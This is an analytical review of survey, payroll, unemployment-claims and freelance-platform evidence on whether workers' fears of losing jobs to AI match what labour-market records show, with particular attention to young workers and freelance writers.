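Fear for one's own job seems to be growing. The Boston Fed found that the share of workers worried about losing their job to AI rose from 5% to just over 10% in a year. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Because both results concern people's own jobs, they support Mercer's rising trend more directly than Pew's figures on national employment do. Far more people still expect others to lose their jobs than fear losing their own. Sixty percent of the Boston Fed's respondents expected layoffs or fewer workers in their own industry because of AI. In trade, manufacturing and transport, 65% expected cuts in their industry,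 while 3% feared for their own job.

### Hours, frequency and tasks

Among people who use generative AI at work, Hartley and colleagues found that each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with a perceived risk 3.2 points higher. They compared workers in the same broad occupational group and adjusted for gender, race, age and education, so the result does not simply reflect programmers using AI more than nurses do. The effect is small. The median user spends five hours a week with AI, and it would take about 22 hours a week to account for the seven-point gap between users and non-users. Most of that gap must have other causes, probably including users' more exposed occupations.

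Makridis found a sharper difference by frequency of use. Across the whole Gallup panel, roughly 3% to 4% of workers thought it *very* likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years. In most waves, that share was more than twice as high among frequent users of AI (daily or several times a week) as among occasional users (a few times a month or a few times a year), a comparison that excludes non-users. The gap peaked at 6.7 percentage points in 2024. In a working paper on the same panel, *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (2026), Makridis reports that frequent use went with a perceived risk between about 3 and 12.9 percentage points higher, depending on the statistical model, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

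Hartley and colleagues think workers judge from their own use of AI whether it could replace them. Someone who watches AI do a central part of their job concludes that an employer could do without them, while someone who uses it for drafting sees it as a helper. Their evidence comes from splitting users at the median of perceived risk and comparing what each half used AI for.

| Task for which people use AI at work | Users with above-median fear | Users with below-median fear |
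|---|---|---|
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| Mathematics | 14.3% | 10.1% |
| Speaking | 13.4% | 8.7% |
| Equipment maintenance | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Critical thinking | 22.6% | 23.9% |
| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% |
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |

The largest difference is for writing, but most people who use AI for writing are not professional writers, so this is weak evidence that writers have little to fear. The occupations that use it most for writing are education and childcare administrators, secretaries, librarians, marketing agents, university teachers of health subjects, estate agents and lawyers. A lawyer who drafts a letter with ChatGPT is still paid for knowing the law, whereas the furniture retailer's copywriter is paid for the text itself. By Hartley and colleagues' reasoning, the copywriter should therefore resemble a programmer more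 than a lawyer. Marketing agents probably do the work closest to copywriting, and they put their risk at 38.4%, the highest of the seven occupations, though there were only 14 of them.

Software developers, who should be the explanation's best case, also fit it somewhat poorly. They use AI for programming more than any other occupation, but they put their risk at 26.4%, barely above the average for all users. Electricians rank near the top in using AI for both programming and speaking, yet the ten in the sample put their risk at 4.5% on average. It is also unclear what respondents meant by using AI for "speaking" or "equipment maintenance". Careless respondents who ticked unlikely boxes and typed in large probabilities could have produced part of the pattern, although the survey included attention checks.

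### When AI makes work faster

If people learn about the threat to their jobs by using AI, those it helps most should see that threat most clearly. Anthropic's study of Claude users partly supports this. Among people whom AI had not slowed down, fear rose steadily with the speedup. A copywriter who now finishes in an hour a set of product pages that once took a day, for example, can see that the retailer has to pay for much less of their time. But people whom AI had slowed down also described a threat to their job relatively often. They included writers and fine artists who found AI too rigid for their work.

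The Boston Fed found nearly the opposite pattern. It asked workers who had some contact with AI whether they felt more productive since it was introduced, and estimated how many of them feared for their jobs after adjusting for income, industry, age, education and other traits.

| "I feel more productive" | Share of these workers | Worried about losing their job to AI | Facing new, unmanageable expectations |
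|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 47% | 6.4% | 2% |
| Neutral | 21% | 21.2% | 19% |
| Strongly agree | 6% | 6.1% | 9% |

Bracha, Hagler and Tang suggest that AI barely affects the jobs of the first group, while the last group uses it in ways that benefit their employer and feels valued for it. They suggest that the neutral workers have started handing tasks to AI without much gain, and that many feel they are falling behind. That reading fits the last column well. But the low fear among the most productive depends on very few people. Even in the whole panel of about 1,300, 6% is fewer than 80 people, and 6.1% of 80 is about five. Some respondents at the other end may also have ticked the lowest box for every question, which would make them look unproductive with AI and unworried.

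The two studies' results may differ by chance, or because working faster is not the same as feeling productive. Anthropic estimated speed from what people wrote. Someone who finishes a day's work in an hour may feel more valuable or more dispensable, and those who feel more valuable are probably more likely to agree strongly with a statement about feeling productive. Anthropic's respondents were also keen enough to hold personal Claude accounts and answer questions about them, whereas nearly half of the Boston Fed's workers saw no gain.

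### Surveys in which non-users fear more

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American policy research organisation, surveyed over 1,500 American workers for *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* and found that those who used AI were less afraid of it. Overall, 24% saw AI as a threat to their own career. Workers who used no AI tools were 18 points more likely than users to say so, a bigger difference than EIG found for any other trait or belief. The gap was 31 points when the question was about jobs in general. EIG suggests that using AI may work like exposure therapy, by showing people what it cannot do.

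Workers who were dissatisfied with their career, thought good jobs were hard to find or believed that America no longer valued hard work were also 9 to 15 percentage points more likely to see a threat to their career. EIG's statistical model explains some of the variation in workers' concern about their own careers, and EIG attributes about 45% of that explained variation to such beliefs, 38% to AI use and 17% to characteristics like income and party. The model may still leave most of the variation unexplained.

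Two other Anthropic surveys also found that heavier users of AI were less worried about their jobs. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans that YouGov ran for Anthropic, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss from AI, compared with 70% of people who did not use it at all. In the Economic Index Survey, according to Anthropic, the people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, even though they expected AI to take on more of their tasks within a year. Evidently they did not think they were closer to losing their jobs because AI could do some of their tasks, which is what the learning explanation would predict. However, the survey compared them only with other regular Claude users, and people who dislike delegating to AI may have stopped using it.

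### What could reconcile the results

In July 2026, SurveyMonkey (2026) and CNBC asked American workers whether AI made their own job feel more or less secure. The sample included 1,686 workers and students, according to CIO Dive, and their answers can be compared by whether and how they use AI. The table shows the result alongside the other comparisons by use.

| Survey | Groups compared | What the question concerned | Result |
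|---|---|---|---|
| Hartley and colleagues | Users and non-users at work | Losing one's own job to generative AI within two years | Average risk: 25% for users, 18% for non-users |
| Makridis (Gallup) | Frequent and infrequent users at work | Technology eliminating one's own job within five years | "Very likely": over twice as common among frequent users |
| SurveyMonkey | Daily, weekly, rarer and non-users at work | Whether AI makes one's own job feel more or less secure | Less secure: 22%, 25%, 24%, 10%. More secure: 27%, 10%, 3%, 4% |
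| EIG | Users and non-users, at work or at home | AI as a threat or an opportunity for one's own career | "Threat": 18 points more common among non-users |
| EIG | The same | AI as a threat or an opportunity for jobs in general | "Threat": 31 points more common among non-users |
| Anthropic (with YouGov) | Daily users at work and non-users | Job loss as a harm of AI | Worried: 54% of daily users, 70% of non-users |

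Much of the conflict disappears when we separate fear for one's own job from fear for jobs in general. Users worry less than non-users about employment in general, but in most of these surveys they worry more about themselves. Jacobs found both tendencies in the same people in Denmark and, especially, India. In India, using AI at work was associated with a perceived threat to one's own job that was 0.28 standard deviations higher and a perceived threat to society that was 0.17 standard deviations lower. Non-users know AI mainly from news about the whole economy, while users have also seen what it does to their own tasks. One exception to the pattern is SurveyMonkey's survey, in which daily users (33%) and non-users (31%) were about equally likely to say that AI made them pessimistic about the job market, and people who used it once a month or less were the most pessimistic, at 52%.

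EIG's result on people's own careers remains an outlier, and the wording may explain part of it. One answer option described AI as a "threat that could harm my career opportunities and/or job satisfaction". A copywriter who expects to keep the job but spend the week correcting chatbot drafts could choose that answer and still report a zero probability of job loss in Hartley and colleagues' survey. EIG also made people choose between threat, opportunity and no effect. Users who saw both danger and promise had to pick one, while non-users had less experience of the promise.

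In SurveyMonkey's figures, the share of people using AI at work who feel less secure because of it stays between 22% and 25% however often they use it, while the share who feel more secure rises with frequency from 3% to 27%. SurveyMonkey describes daily users as the only group for whom the net effect is positive, with more of them feeling secure than insecure because of AI. That net effect hides the fact that daily users are still twice as likely as non-users to feel less secure.

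The conflict may also arise because EIG counted people who used AI only at home as users, whereas Hartley and colleagues would have counted them as non-users. In EIG's survey, 64% of respondents used AI for personal tasks, their job or both, and 36% used it for their job, so 28% used it only at home. If we treat EIG's 18-point gap as a simple difference, about 18% of its users and 36% of its non-users saw a threat to their career. Regrouping people by use at work would reverse the result only if fewer than about 10% of the home-only users saw such a threat. That rate would be remarkably low, so the definition of use is unlikely to account for the whole conflict.

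Even surveys of AI use at work disagree about frequent users, with Gallup finding much more fear among them and SurveyMonkey not. Gallup's strongest result is about the few people who think it very likely that their job will be eliminated, while SurveyMonkey's is about anyone who feels less secure. Both could be right if frequent users are more likely to be convinced either that their job will go or that it is safe. In SurveyMonkey's spring survey, 36% of people who used AI daily or weekly had become more optimistic about the job market because of AI, and 35% had become more pessimistic.

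However, the two firms' frequent users may not be the same kind of people. SurveyMonkey counted about 29% of workers as daily users in July 2026. Kemp, in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, reports only 13% from Gallup's February survey of 23,717 employees. Use probably grew between the surveys, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

### Who uses AI, and whether use changes fear

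Heavy users differ from other workers in ways that could raise or lower their fear. Hartley and colleagues found that exposed occupations adopt AI more, which should make users more afraid. But users also tend to be more senior, which should make them less afraid. Makridis reports in *The Organizational Transmission of AI* that by early 2026 the percentage of frequent users had reached the low 40s among senior leaders, compared with the low 20s among individual contributors. Top executives also feel safer in their jobs than other staff, so the greater fear among Gallup's frequent users probably appears despite their seniority.

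Enthusiasm for technology probably explains a good part of why AI users were less worried in Anthropic's survey of 52,000 Americans. Daily users at work were 16 points less worried than non-users about job loss, and also 16 points less worried about people growing dependent on AI for their thinking (46% against 62%). If experience with AI had shown users that their jobs were safe, we would expect a larger difference for jobs than for dependency. Anthropic notes that people who used AI every day both at work and at home were less worried about every harm on its list, and attributes this to the outlook of early adopters.

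In *Substance or Spectacle?*, a bulletin from the Phoenix Center, a policy research institute in Washington, Ford (2026) compared heavy users of AI with light users, reweighting the light users to match the heavy users in age, income, industry and other traits. Ford reasoned that heavy use could make a general danger feel personal, help people explain why it wouldn't affect them, or change nothing. Among people who expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally, 59% of heavy users and 49% of light users also expected a major impact on themselves. Among people who expected no major impact on workers generally, heavy use made no difference to whether they expected one on themselves.

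The result suggests that using AI makes the general danger feel personal, but the data tell us little about generative AI. Pew collected them from 12 to 18 December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Thirty-five percent of the workers counted as heavy users, so most of those users must have been thinking of other kinds of AI. A "major impact" over twenty years could also be welcome. Ford acknowledges that unmeasured differences may remain and that people who already connect AI with their own work may use it more for that reason.

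Fear could also lead people to use AI or to avoid it. The copywriter might learn to use a chatbot because the retailer's marketing manager already has, or refuse to touch it on principle. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) treats perceived losses of skill, status and control as possible predictors of how much employees use AI. Its data come from a single survey, so they cannot show whether fear or use comes first either.

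Gallup's panel has the best design of these studies because it follows the same workers over time, which removes constant differences between people, such as a gloomy temperament. Makridis found that the link between frequent use and fear was 6.8 points weaker among workers who gave the highest rating for being treated with respect. In one of the strictest models in the working paper, the link is about 6 points to begin with, so respectful treatment would remove it. The link was also weaker among workers who felt their organisation cared about their wellbeing, by 11.1 points in the Gallup article and by up to 9.0 in the working paper. Good management made little difference to fear among infrequent users.

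In periods when workers in the panel thought their job was at least somewhat likely to disappear, their engagement and satisfaction were about a fifth of a standard deviation lower. They also felt more burnt out and were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be looking for another job.

The Gallup article concludes that AI use "raises anxiety about job displacement", but the panel data cannot establish this because following the same people over time does not rule out causes that change during the study. If a firm announces cuts and tells the remaining staff to use AI every day, its workers may start using AI more, fear for their jobs and feel less respected, all in the same year. To isolate the effect of AI use, an employer would have to give an AI tool to randomly chosen staff and later ask all staff about their jobs.

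## What payroll, vacancy and layoff records show

American and Danish records contain little evidence that large numbers of workers in exposed occupations are losing their jobs to AI. There is more evidence that young people find it harder to get into those occupations.

### Job postings and job losses in exposed occupations

Hartley and colleagues compared their survey of workers' fears with two American data sources. The company Lightcast supplied counts of job postings from February 2021 to February 2025. The Current Population Survey (CPS), the government's monthly labour force survey, covers the same people in consecutive months, so it records who has moved from a job into unemployment. The CPS data run to November 2025.

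Difference-in-differences studies use less exposed occupations to estimate what would have happened without AI. Suppose that after ChatGPT's release, monthly postings for copywriters fell from 1,000 to 800, while those for electricians fell from 1,000 to 900. A weak economy could explain the drop of 100 that both occupations share. The method attributes the copywriters' further drop of 100 to generative AI, because they are much more exposed to it.

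The real analysis covers 85 groups of occupations with many levels of exposure. In words, the equation is:

outcome in an occupation and month = the occupation's usual level + the month's change common to all occupations + effect × exposure (from December 2022 only) + an unexplained remainder

The estimated effect depends on the assumption of parallel trends, that without ChatGPT, occupations at every level of exposure would have followed the same trend. The assumption would fail if retailers had cut their marketing budgets in 2023 anyway but still needed electricians. Economists can't observe what would have happened without ChatGPT, so they check whether the groups followed the same trend before its release. For job losses, Hartley and colleagues found no sign that the groups had diverged, although the data begin only in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

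To put the results in more familiar units, they converted exposure into predicted adoption, the share of an occupation's workers who would use AI at work if adoption depended only on the exposure score. They did not use actual adoption rates because a struggling firm may push its staff to use AI, and AI would then seem to have caused cuts that were coming anyway. An increase of ten percentage points in predicted adoption corresponds to a beta about 0.30 higher, the difference between the invented copywriter's 0.55 and an occupation at 0.25.

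An occupation with predicted adoption ten points higher had 2.7% fewer postings after ChatGPT's release than the comparison would predict (standard error 2.7). The share of its workers moving into unemployment each month was also 0.14 percentage points higher (standard error 0.12). Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. The data are compatible with a fall in postings of up to about 8% and a rise in monthly moves into unemployment of up to 0.37 points. Because only about 1.1% of workers move into unemployment in a typical month, a rise of 0.37 points would be an increase of about a third. Hartley and colleagues conclude that they can rule out anything close to the displacement people fear, but their estimates do not exclude an increase of that size.

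The result for postings also depends on the exposure score. When the researchers replaced beta with Anthropic's observed exposure, a ten-point increase in predicted adoption was associated with about 11% fewer postings, a statistically significant estimate. They distrust this estimate because observed exposure depends on use, and firms may use AI most where they were already under pressure to cut labour costs. They avoided using actual adoption for the same reason. The worry is reasonable, since technology firms, whose programmers use AI heavily, were reversing a pandemic hiring boom at the time. But beta also counts tasks for which nobody yet uses AI, so it may dilute a real effect. The paper's conclusion that its findings hold under an alternative exposure measure is true of job losses but not of postings.

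### Setting the fear against the record

Workers on average saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. If the risk is the same every month, that equals a monthly risk of 1 − 0.8^(1/24), or about 0.93%. The actual rate of moves into unemployment, from all causes, is about 1.1% a month. For the workers' estimate to describe the present, AI would have to account for more than four-fifths of those moves. If losses to AI came on top of the others, the rate would nearly double to about 2%, an increase economists could see without difference-in-differences analysis.

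This comparison is rough because moves into unemployment include people who quit, and exclude people who lose a job but either find another before the next survey interview or stop looking for work. Still, the average fear of job loss is far above any rate of job loss recorded up to late 2025.

The fear may still prove right, because the workers were making a forecast. Those who answered in March 2026 were forecasting the period up to March 2028, and the earliest answers, from 2025, cover the period up to 2027. The postings data end in February 2025, around the time Hartley and colleagues first asked about job loss.

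Difference-in-differences also misses any effect common to all occupations. People who expect to be laid off tend to spend less. If fear of AI made copywriters and programmers eat out less often, some waiters would lose their jobs, even though AI can do little of a waiter's work. If job losses rose equally in every occupation, the equation would count the rise as part of the month's common change, and the estimated effect of AI would be zero.

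The method can test whether exposed workers lose their jobs more often than others, but workers expect only a modest difference. They put the chance of job loss over two years at 21% in more exposed occupations and 16% in the rest, or about 0.98% and 0.72% a month. If the two groups' beta scores are about 0.30 apart, Hartley and colleagues could not rule out a difference of that size, roughly 0.25 percentage points a month. The study might therefore have found no effect even if workers were exactly right about how much exposure adds to their risk.

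### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of harm comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that used ADP's payroll service continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by GPT-4's ratings of exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed group. They conclude there is no sign of economy-wide displacement.

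Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed occupations had grown at the same rate as in the others, there would have been 110 young workers in June 2026 for every 100 in November 2022, instead of 89. Brynjolfsson and colleagues emphasise this 19% shortfall, nearly half of which is missed growth rather than a fall in employment. Across all occupations, employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%. Experienced workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap.

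Earlier versions gave lower figures, but they used a different measure and can't be compared directly with the latest 19%. The first, from August 2025, reported a relative decline of 13%, and *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported 16% that November. Both figures came from a regression that compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month, so that a hiring freeze across a whole firm would not count as an effect of AI. On the new measure, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% about a year later.

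Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now prefer the simpler measure because it requires no modelling choices. It is also more stable. In the August 2025 release, the regression estimate of the relative decline in the most exposed group was about 11%. With the same specification, current data and better matching of job titles to occupations, the estimate is about 5% and no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimate for the second most exposed group rose from about 10% to about 12%. The within-firm evidence is therefore weaker than the headline figures suggest, particularly for the occupations where any effect of AI should be largest.

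Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly have Claude do tasks for them. In occupations where people mostly use it as an assistant, there was no such pattern, and employment of workers over 40 grew somewhat faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and complements knowledge gained from experience. If they are right, a junior copywriter who knows the rules of a good product page is easier to replace than a senior one who knows what a particular client will reject.

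The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates these results monthly on a public dashboard. According to the 21 October 2026 release, the declines had deepened for workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, and workers up to age 34 showed muted signs of a similar pattern.

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | Yearly change since November 2022 | Change in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Women, most exposed fifth of occupations | −4.5% | −5.4% |
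| Women, least exposed fifth | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men, most exposed fifth | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Men, least exposed fifth | +2.7% | +1.1% |

Employment in the most exposed occupations is shrinking faster than before, but employment in the least exposed occupations has weakened too. Among young women, the gap between the two groups was 5.8 points a year over the whole period and 1.8 points in the past year. A growing part of young women's employment problems must therefore come from something other than their occupation's exposure to AI. The least exposed fifth has only about 6% of the sample's employment, so its figures may be less typical of young workers generally.

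### Interest rates, timing and other explanations

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Some economists, including Iscenko and Curto Millet, have suggested that higher rates might explain the fall in hiring. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that the occupations most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI. In the August revision, after adjusting for this sensitivity, the decline for young workers in the most exposed occupations was about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed.

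However, their measure of sensitivity is based on changes in interest rates before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that produce goods. A software start-up that stopped hiring graduates because its investors had become cautious could count as insensitive to interest rates. The measure also does not distinguish young workers from older ones. The better argument against interest rates as the explanation is that the gap kept widening into 2026, long after rates had peaked.

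The critics have a stronger case on timing. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations began to fall behind soon after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for changes at each firm, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they accept that the earlier declines were probably due at least partly to other causes. An AI effect that began in 2024 is more plausible, but the 19% shortfall includes all of the decline since November 2022, even from the months when AI was probably not the main cause.

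Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when people who could work from home were more likely to keep their jobs during the pandemic. Since that peak, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 30 points relative to the least exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that 13 of those points reversed the pandemic gain and that the other 17 took relative employment below its level in 2018 and 2019, so a return to normal can't explain those 17 points.

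Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation weakened the result more than any other adjustment in the study. It halved the relative decline, from about 18 points to 9, and left it only marginally significant. This is hard to interpret because almost all graduate occupations are exposed to AI. If the pandemic left recent graduates with weaker skills, employers may have hired fewer of them for that reason, and 9 points is the fairer estimate. But if AI threatens graduates because it can reproduce what they learned at university, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study was meant to measure.

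Researchers also disagree about the role of remote work, which may make firms less willing to hire beginners. Using online professional profiles, Lambert and Schindler found that controlling for remote work removed much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on ADP's payroll records, the link with AI exposure remained, but the link with remote work did not.

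ADP's clients are also larger on average than American employers as a whole and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13 points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap was 2 points and indistinguishable from zero. Within professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23 points in the ADP sample and 21 in the survey. Most of the difference between the sources comes from education, health care and public administration. The finding is therefore better supported for the kinds of offices where copywriters and programmers work than for the whole economy.

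### Firms that adopted chatbots in Denmark

If AI is the cause, employment should change most at firms that use it. This is hard to check with American payroll records because ADP removes the firms' names before researchers see the data. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of chatbot use to Danish administrative records. The late-2024 survey covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including journalists, marketing professionals and software developers.

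Researchers used difference-in-differences to compare people who used chatbots with people in similar jobs who did not. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. They found no significant effects in any of the 11 occupations, or among people who used chatbots daily. Workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots did not hire fewer people or lose more staff than other workplaces.

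Early-career employment in exposed occupations declined in Denmark, as it did in the United States. But Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms adopting chatbots were not driving the decline. This is the most direct evidence against AI as the explanation, at least up to December 2024, when their records end.

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't does not settle whether AI reduces employment, because AI can reduce employment at firms that don't use it. For example, a furniture retailer might pay an agency to write its product pages. If the retailer starts drafting the pages with a chatbot, the agency may stop hiring juniors even though none of its own staff use AI, while the retailer's headcount stays the same. The comparison would then show no harm from adoption, or even a benefit. Firms may also put off hiring before they adopt AI because they expect it to improve.

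In the Danish survey, about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI initiatives had also taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots, compared with 8% elsewhere. These included reviewing what the AI produced. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Workers can therefore feel a good deal of qualitative insecurity even when their hours and earnings don't change.

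### Layoffs, unemployment claims and job searches

Unemployment insurance claims show layoffs sooner than most official statistics. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) matched claimants' previous occupations to exposure scores. They found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026. The most exposed group filed 30.3% of claims in 2023–2025, up from 27.8% in 2017–2019, but the increase was not statistically significant. In the October 2026 figures from California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), claims from highly exposed occupations averaged about 49,800 a month, slightly fewer than a month earlier.

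Claims did rise after 2022, and stayed high, among graduates from exposed occupations and among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. They were also high in technology-related sectors. Hyman and colleagues warn that technology firms were shedding staff they had hired during the pandemic, although that explanation is less convincing for claims in 2025 and 2026. To check their method, they looked at large layoffs plausibly linked to AI and found clear jumps in claims from exposed workers afterwards. The method can therefore detect such layoffs, but there have been too few to change the state total.

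Anthropic's March 2026 study used the CPS to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure with unemployment among workers with none. The gap between the two groups had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. The study could have detected an increase of about one percentage point relative to the unexposed group, which would be large for a group with an unemployment rate of about 3%.

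Anthropic found that about 2% of people aged 22 to 25 started a job in an unexposed occupation each month, and that this rate held steady. The rate at which they entered highly exposed occupations was 14% lower on average than in 2022, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such drop. Some of the young people who didn't enter exposed occupations may have stayed in their existing jobs, found other work or gone back to university rather than become unemployed.

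The newest studies also point to hiring, but they disagree about unemployment. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Cleveland Fed commentary from November, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. These workers were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not losing or leaving jobs faster than before. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab's October analysis also found no clear link between AI and employment.

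These results conflict less than they seem to, because Kaymak compared occupations, whereas Fairlie and Wu mainly compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. If exposed workers of all ages and backgrounds were having trouble finding jobs, Fairlie and Wu's main comparison might not show it.

In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (2026), Atkinson and Yamco of the Dallas Fed attribute the drop mainly to fewer young people moving straight into work from outside the workforce, as many students do when they graduate. They found that layoffs and slower job-finding among the unemployed mattered less. New graduates may never appear in unemployment figures for an exposed occupation, because someone who has not yet worked has no previous occupation for the Current Population Survey to record.

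| Study | Layoffs and unemployment in exposed work | Hiring and entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hartley and colleagues | No clear rise in job losses to November 2025 | No clear fall in postings by beta; an 11% fall by observed exposure |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Separations of young workers fell at least as much as in less exposed work, to June 2026 | Fewer hires aged 22 to 25 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | No difference between adopting and other workplaces, to December 2024 | No difference |
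| Hyman and colleagues | No statewide rise in claims to May 2026; higher among exposed graduates | Not measured |
| Anthropic | No clear rise in unemployment | 14% lower rate of job starts at ages 22 to 25 |
| Atkinson and Yamco | Layoffs not the main cause of young workers' lower employment | Fewer young people entering from outside the workforce |
| Kaymak | Unemployment up more, but separations no faster | Longer job searches |

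### How slower hiring hurts people without layoffs

An occupation can shrink without anyone being laid off. Suppose a country's retailers employ 1,000 junior copywriters. Each year 20% of them leave for promotions or other work, and the retailers hire 200 replacements. If the retailers cut hiring to 150 a year, the number of juniors falls to 950 after one year, 910 after two and 878 after three, a drop of 12% with no layoffs. The cut hurts people applying for a first job, who face a quarter fewer openings from the first year on.

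Slower hiring raises unemployment even when layoffs are flat. If each month 1.1% of workers become unemployed and 25% of the unemployed find work, the unemployment rate settles at 1.1 / (1.1 + 25), or about 4.2%. If only 20% find work each month, the rate rises to about 5.2%, and the average search lasts five months instead of four.

The records therefore give most support to the fears of people trying to enter exposed occupations. The British students who expected a much tougher job market by graduation had some reason to, as did the early-career Claude users who worried more than their seniors. The records show little sign so far that people already established in exposed work are more likely to be dismissed. The main exceptions are the Californian graduates and technology workers whose unemployment claims rose, though AI may not be the cause.

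Established workers may still have good reason to be more afraid than they were in 2022, because fear of losing a job depends on how bad the loss would be as well as how likely it is. If Kaymak is right, a copywriter whose risk of dismissal has not changed would now spend longer out of work if dismissed. A survey that measures only how likely workers think they are to lose their jobs would not detect that change.

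None of these sources covers freelancers well. Payroll records include only employees, and California Policy Lab notes that unemployment claims leave out the self-employed. If a retailer stops sending work to a freelance copywriter, the loss isn't recorded as a layoff or a withdrawn vacancy.

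## What happened to freelance writing and design work

Online freelance platforms record much of the lost work that doesn't appear in payroll data. Upwork, one of the largest, keeps records of job posts, contracts and pay. Studies of such records consistently find that demand for freelance writing has fallen since ChatGPT's release, but the evidence on design is more mixed.

Suppose a furniture retailer employs one copywriter and buys its newsletters from another through Upwork. When the marketing manager starts drafting with a chatbot, the employee may have less to write but still draws a salary and can take on other tasks. The freelancer has a separate contract for each newsletter, so the retailer can stop ordering next week without dismissing anyone. *Is generative AI a job killer?*, published by Brookings and written by researchers who conducted one of the first platform studies, explains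 that AI can't easily replace a whole job because employees also attend meetings, answer emails and deal with clients. A freelance contract, however, may cover only a single task that AI does well.

### The first estimates

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, collected the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared people who offered writing, editing and proofreading with people in less affected occupations. After ChatGPT's release, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2% relative to the others. After OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, jobs for designers, image editors and artists fell by 2.1% and their earnings by 5.2%. Because the two groups lost similar amounts of work at different times, a coincidence such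 as a slump in marketing budgets is a less likely explanation.

The average freelancer in the sample earned only about $200 a month on the platform, so a 5.2% drop is about $10. But the chance that a writer started any new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth, which sounds much worse than a 2% drop in the number of jobs.

The two results are compatible because the 2% measures a change in transformed job counts and probably understates how much work the writers lost. Many freelancers have no new jobs in a given month, and zero has no logarithm, so Hui and colleagues used a similar function that accepts zeros (the inverse hyperbolic sine). It turns one job into 0.88 and no jobs into 0. Suppose 12 in 100 freelancers have one job each and the rest have none, and later only 10.8 in 100 have one. The number of jobs has fallen by 10%, but the average of the transformed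 numbers has fallen by about 0.011, which a researcher would report as roughly 1%.

A good track record did not protect freelancers. Those with higher past earnings may even have lost more, though Hui and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, presents it as a firm result and quotes Hui as saying that every 1% of extra past earnings meant a further 1.7% fall in monthly income. The paper describes the result in the same way, but this can hardly be right. Someone who had earned 10% more than a colleague would have lost roughly an extra 17% of their income, over three times the average loss. The 1.7% fall probably applies to past earnings nearly three times as high, which is one unit on a logarithmic scale.

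In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) counted the jobs that clients posted rather than the jobs that freelancers got. They analysed about 1.2 million fixed-price posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed platform, using an algorithm to group posts by the skills clients requested together. The comparison group was data entry, audio and video work, which the researchers call manual-intensive. Relative to that group, writing posts fell by 30% in the eight months after ChatGPT's release, and posts for software, app and web development fell by 21%. After the release of image generators, graphic design posts fell by 18% and 3D modelling posts by 16%.

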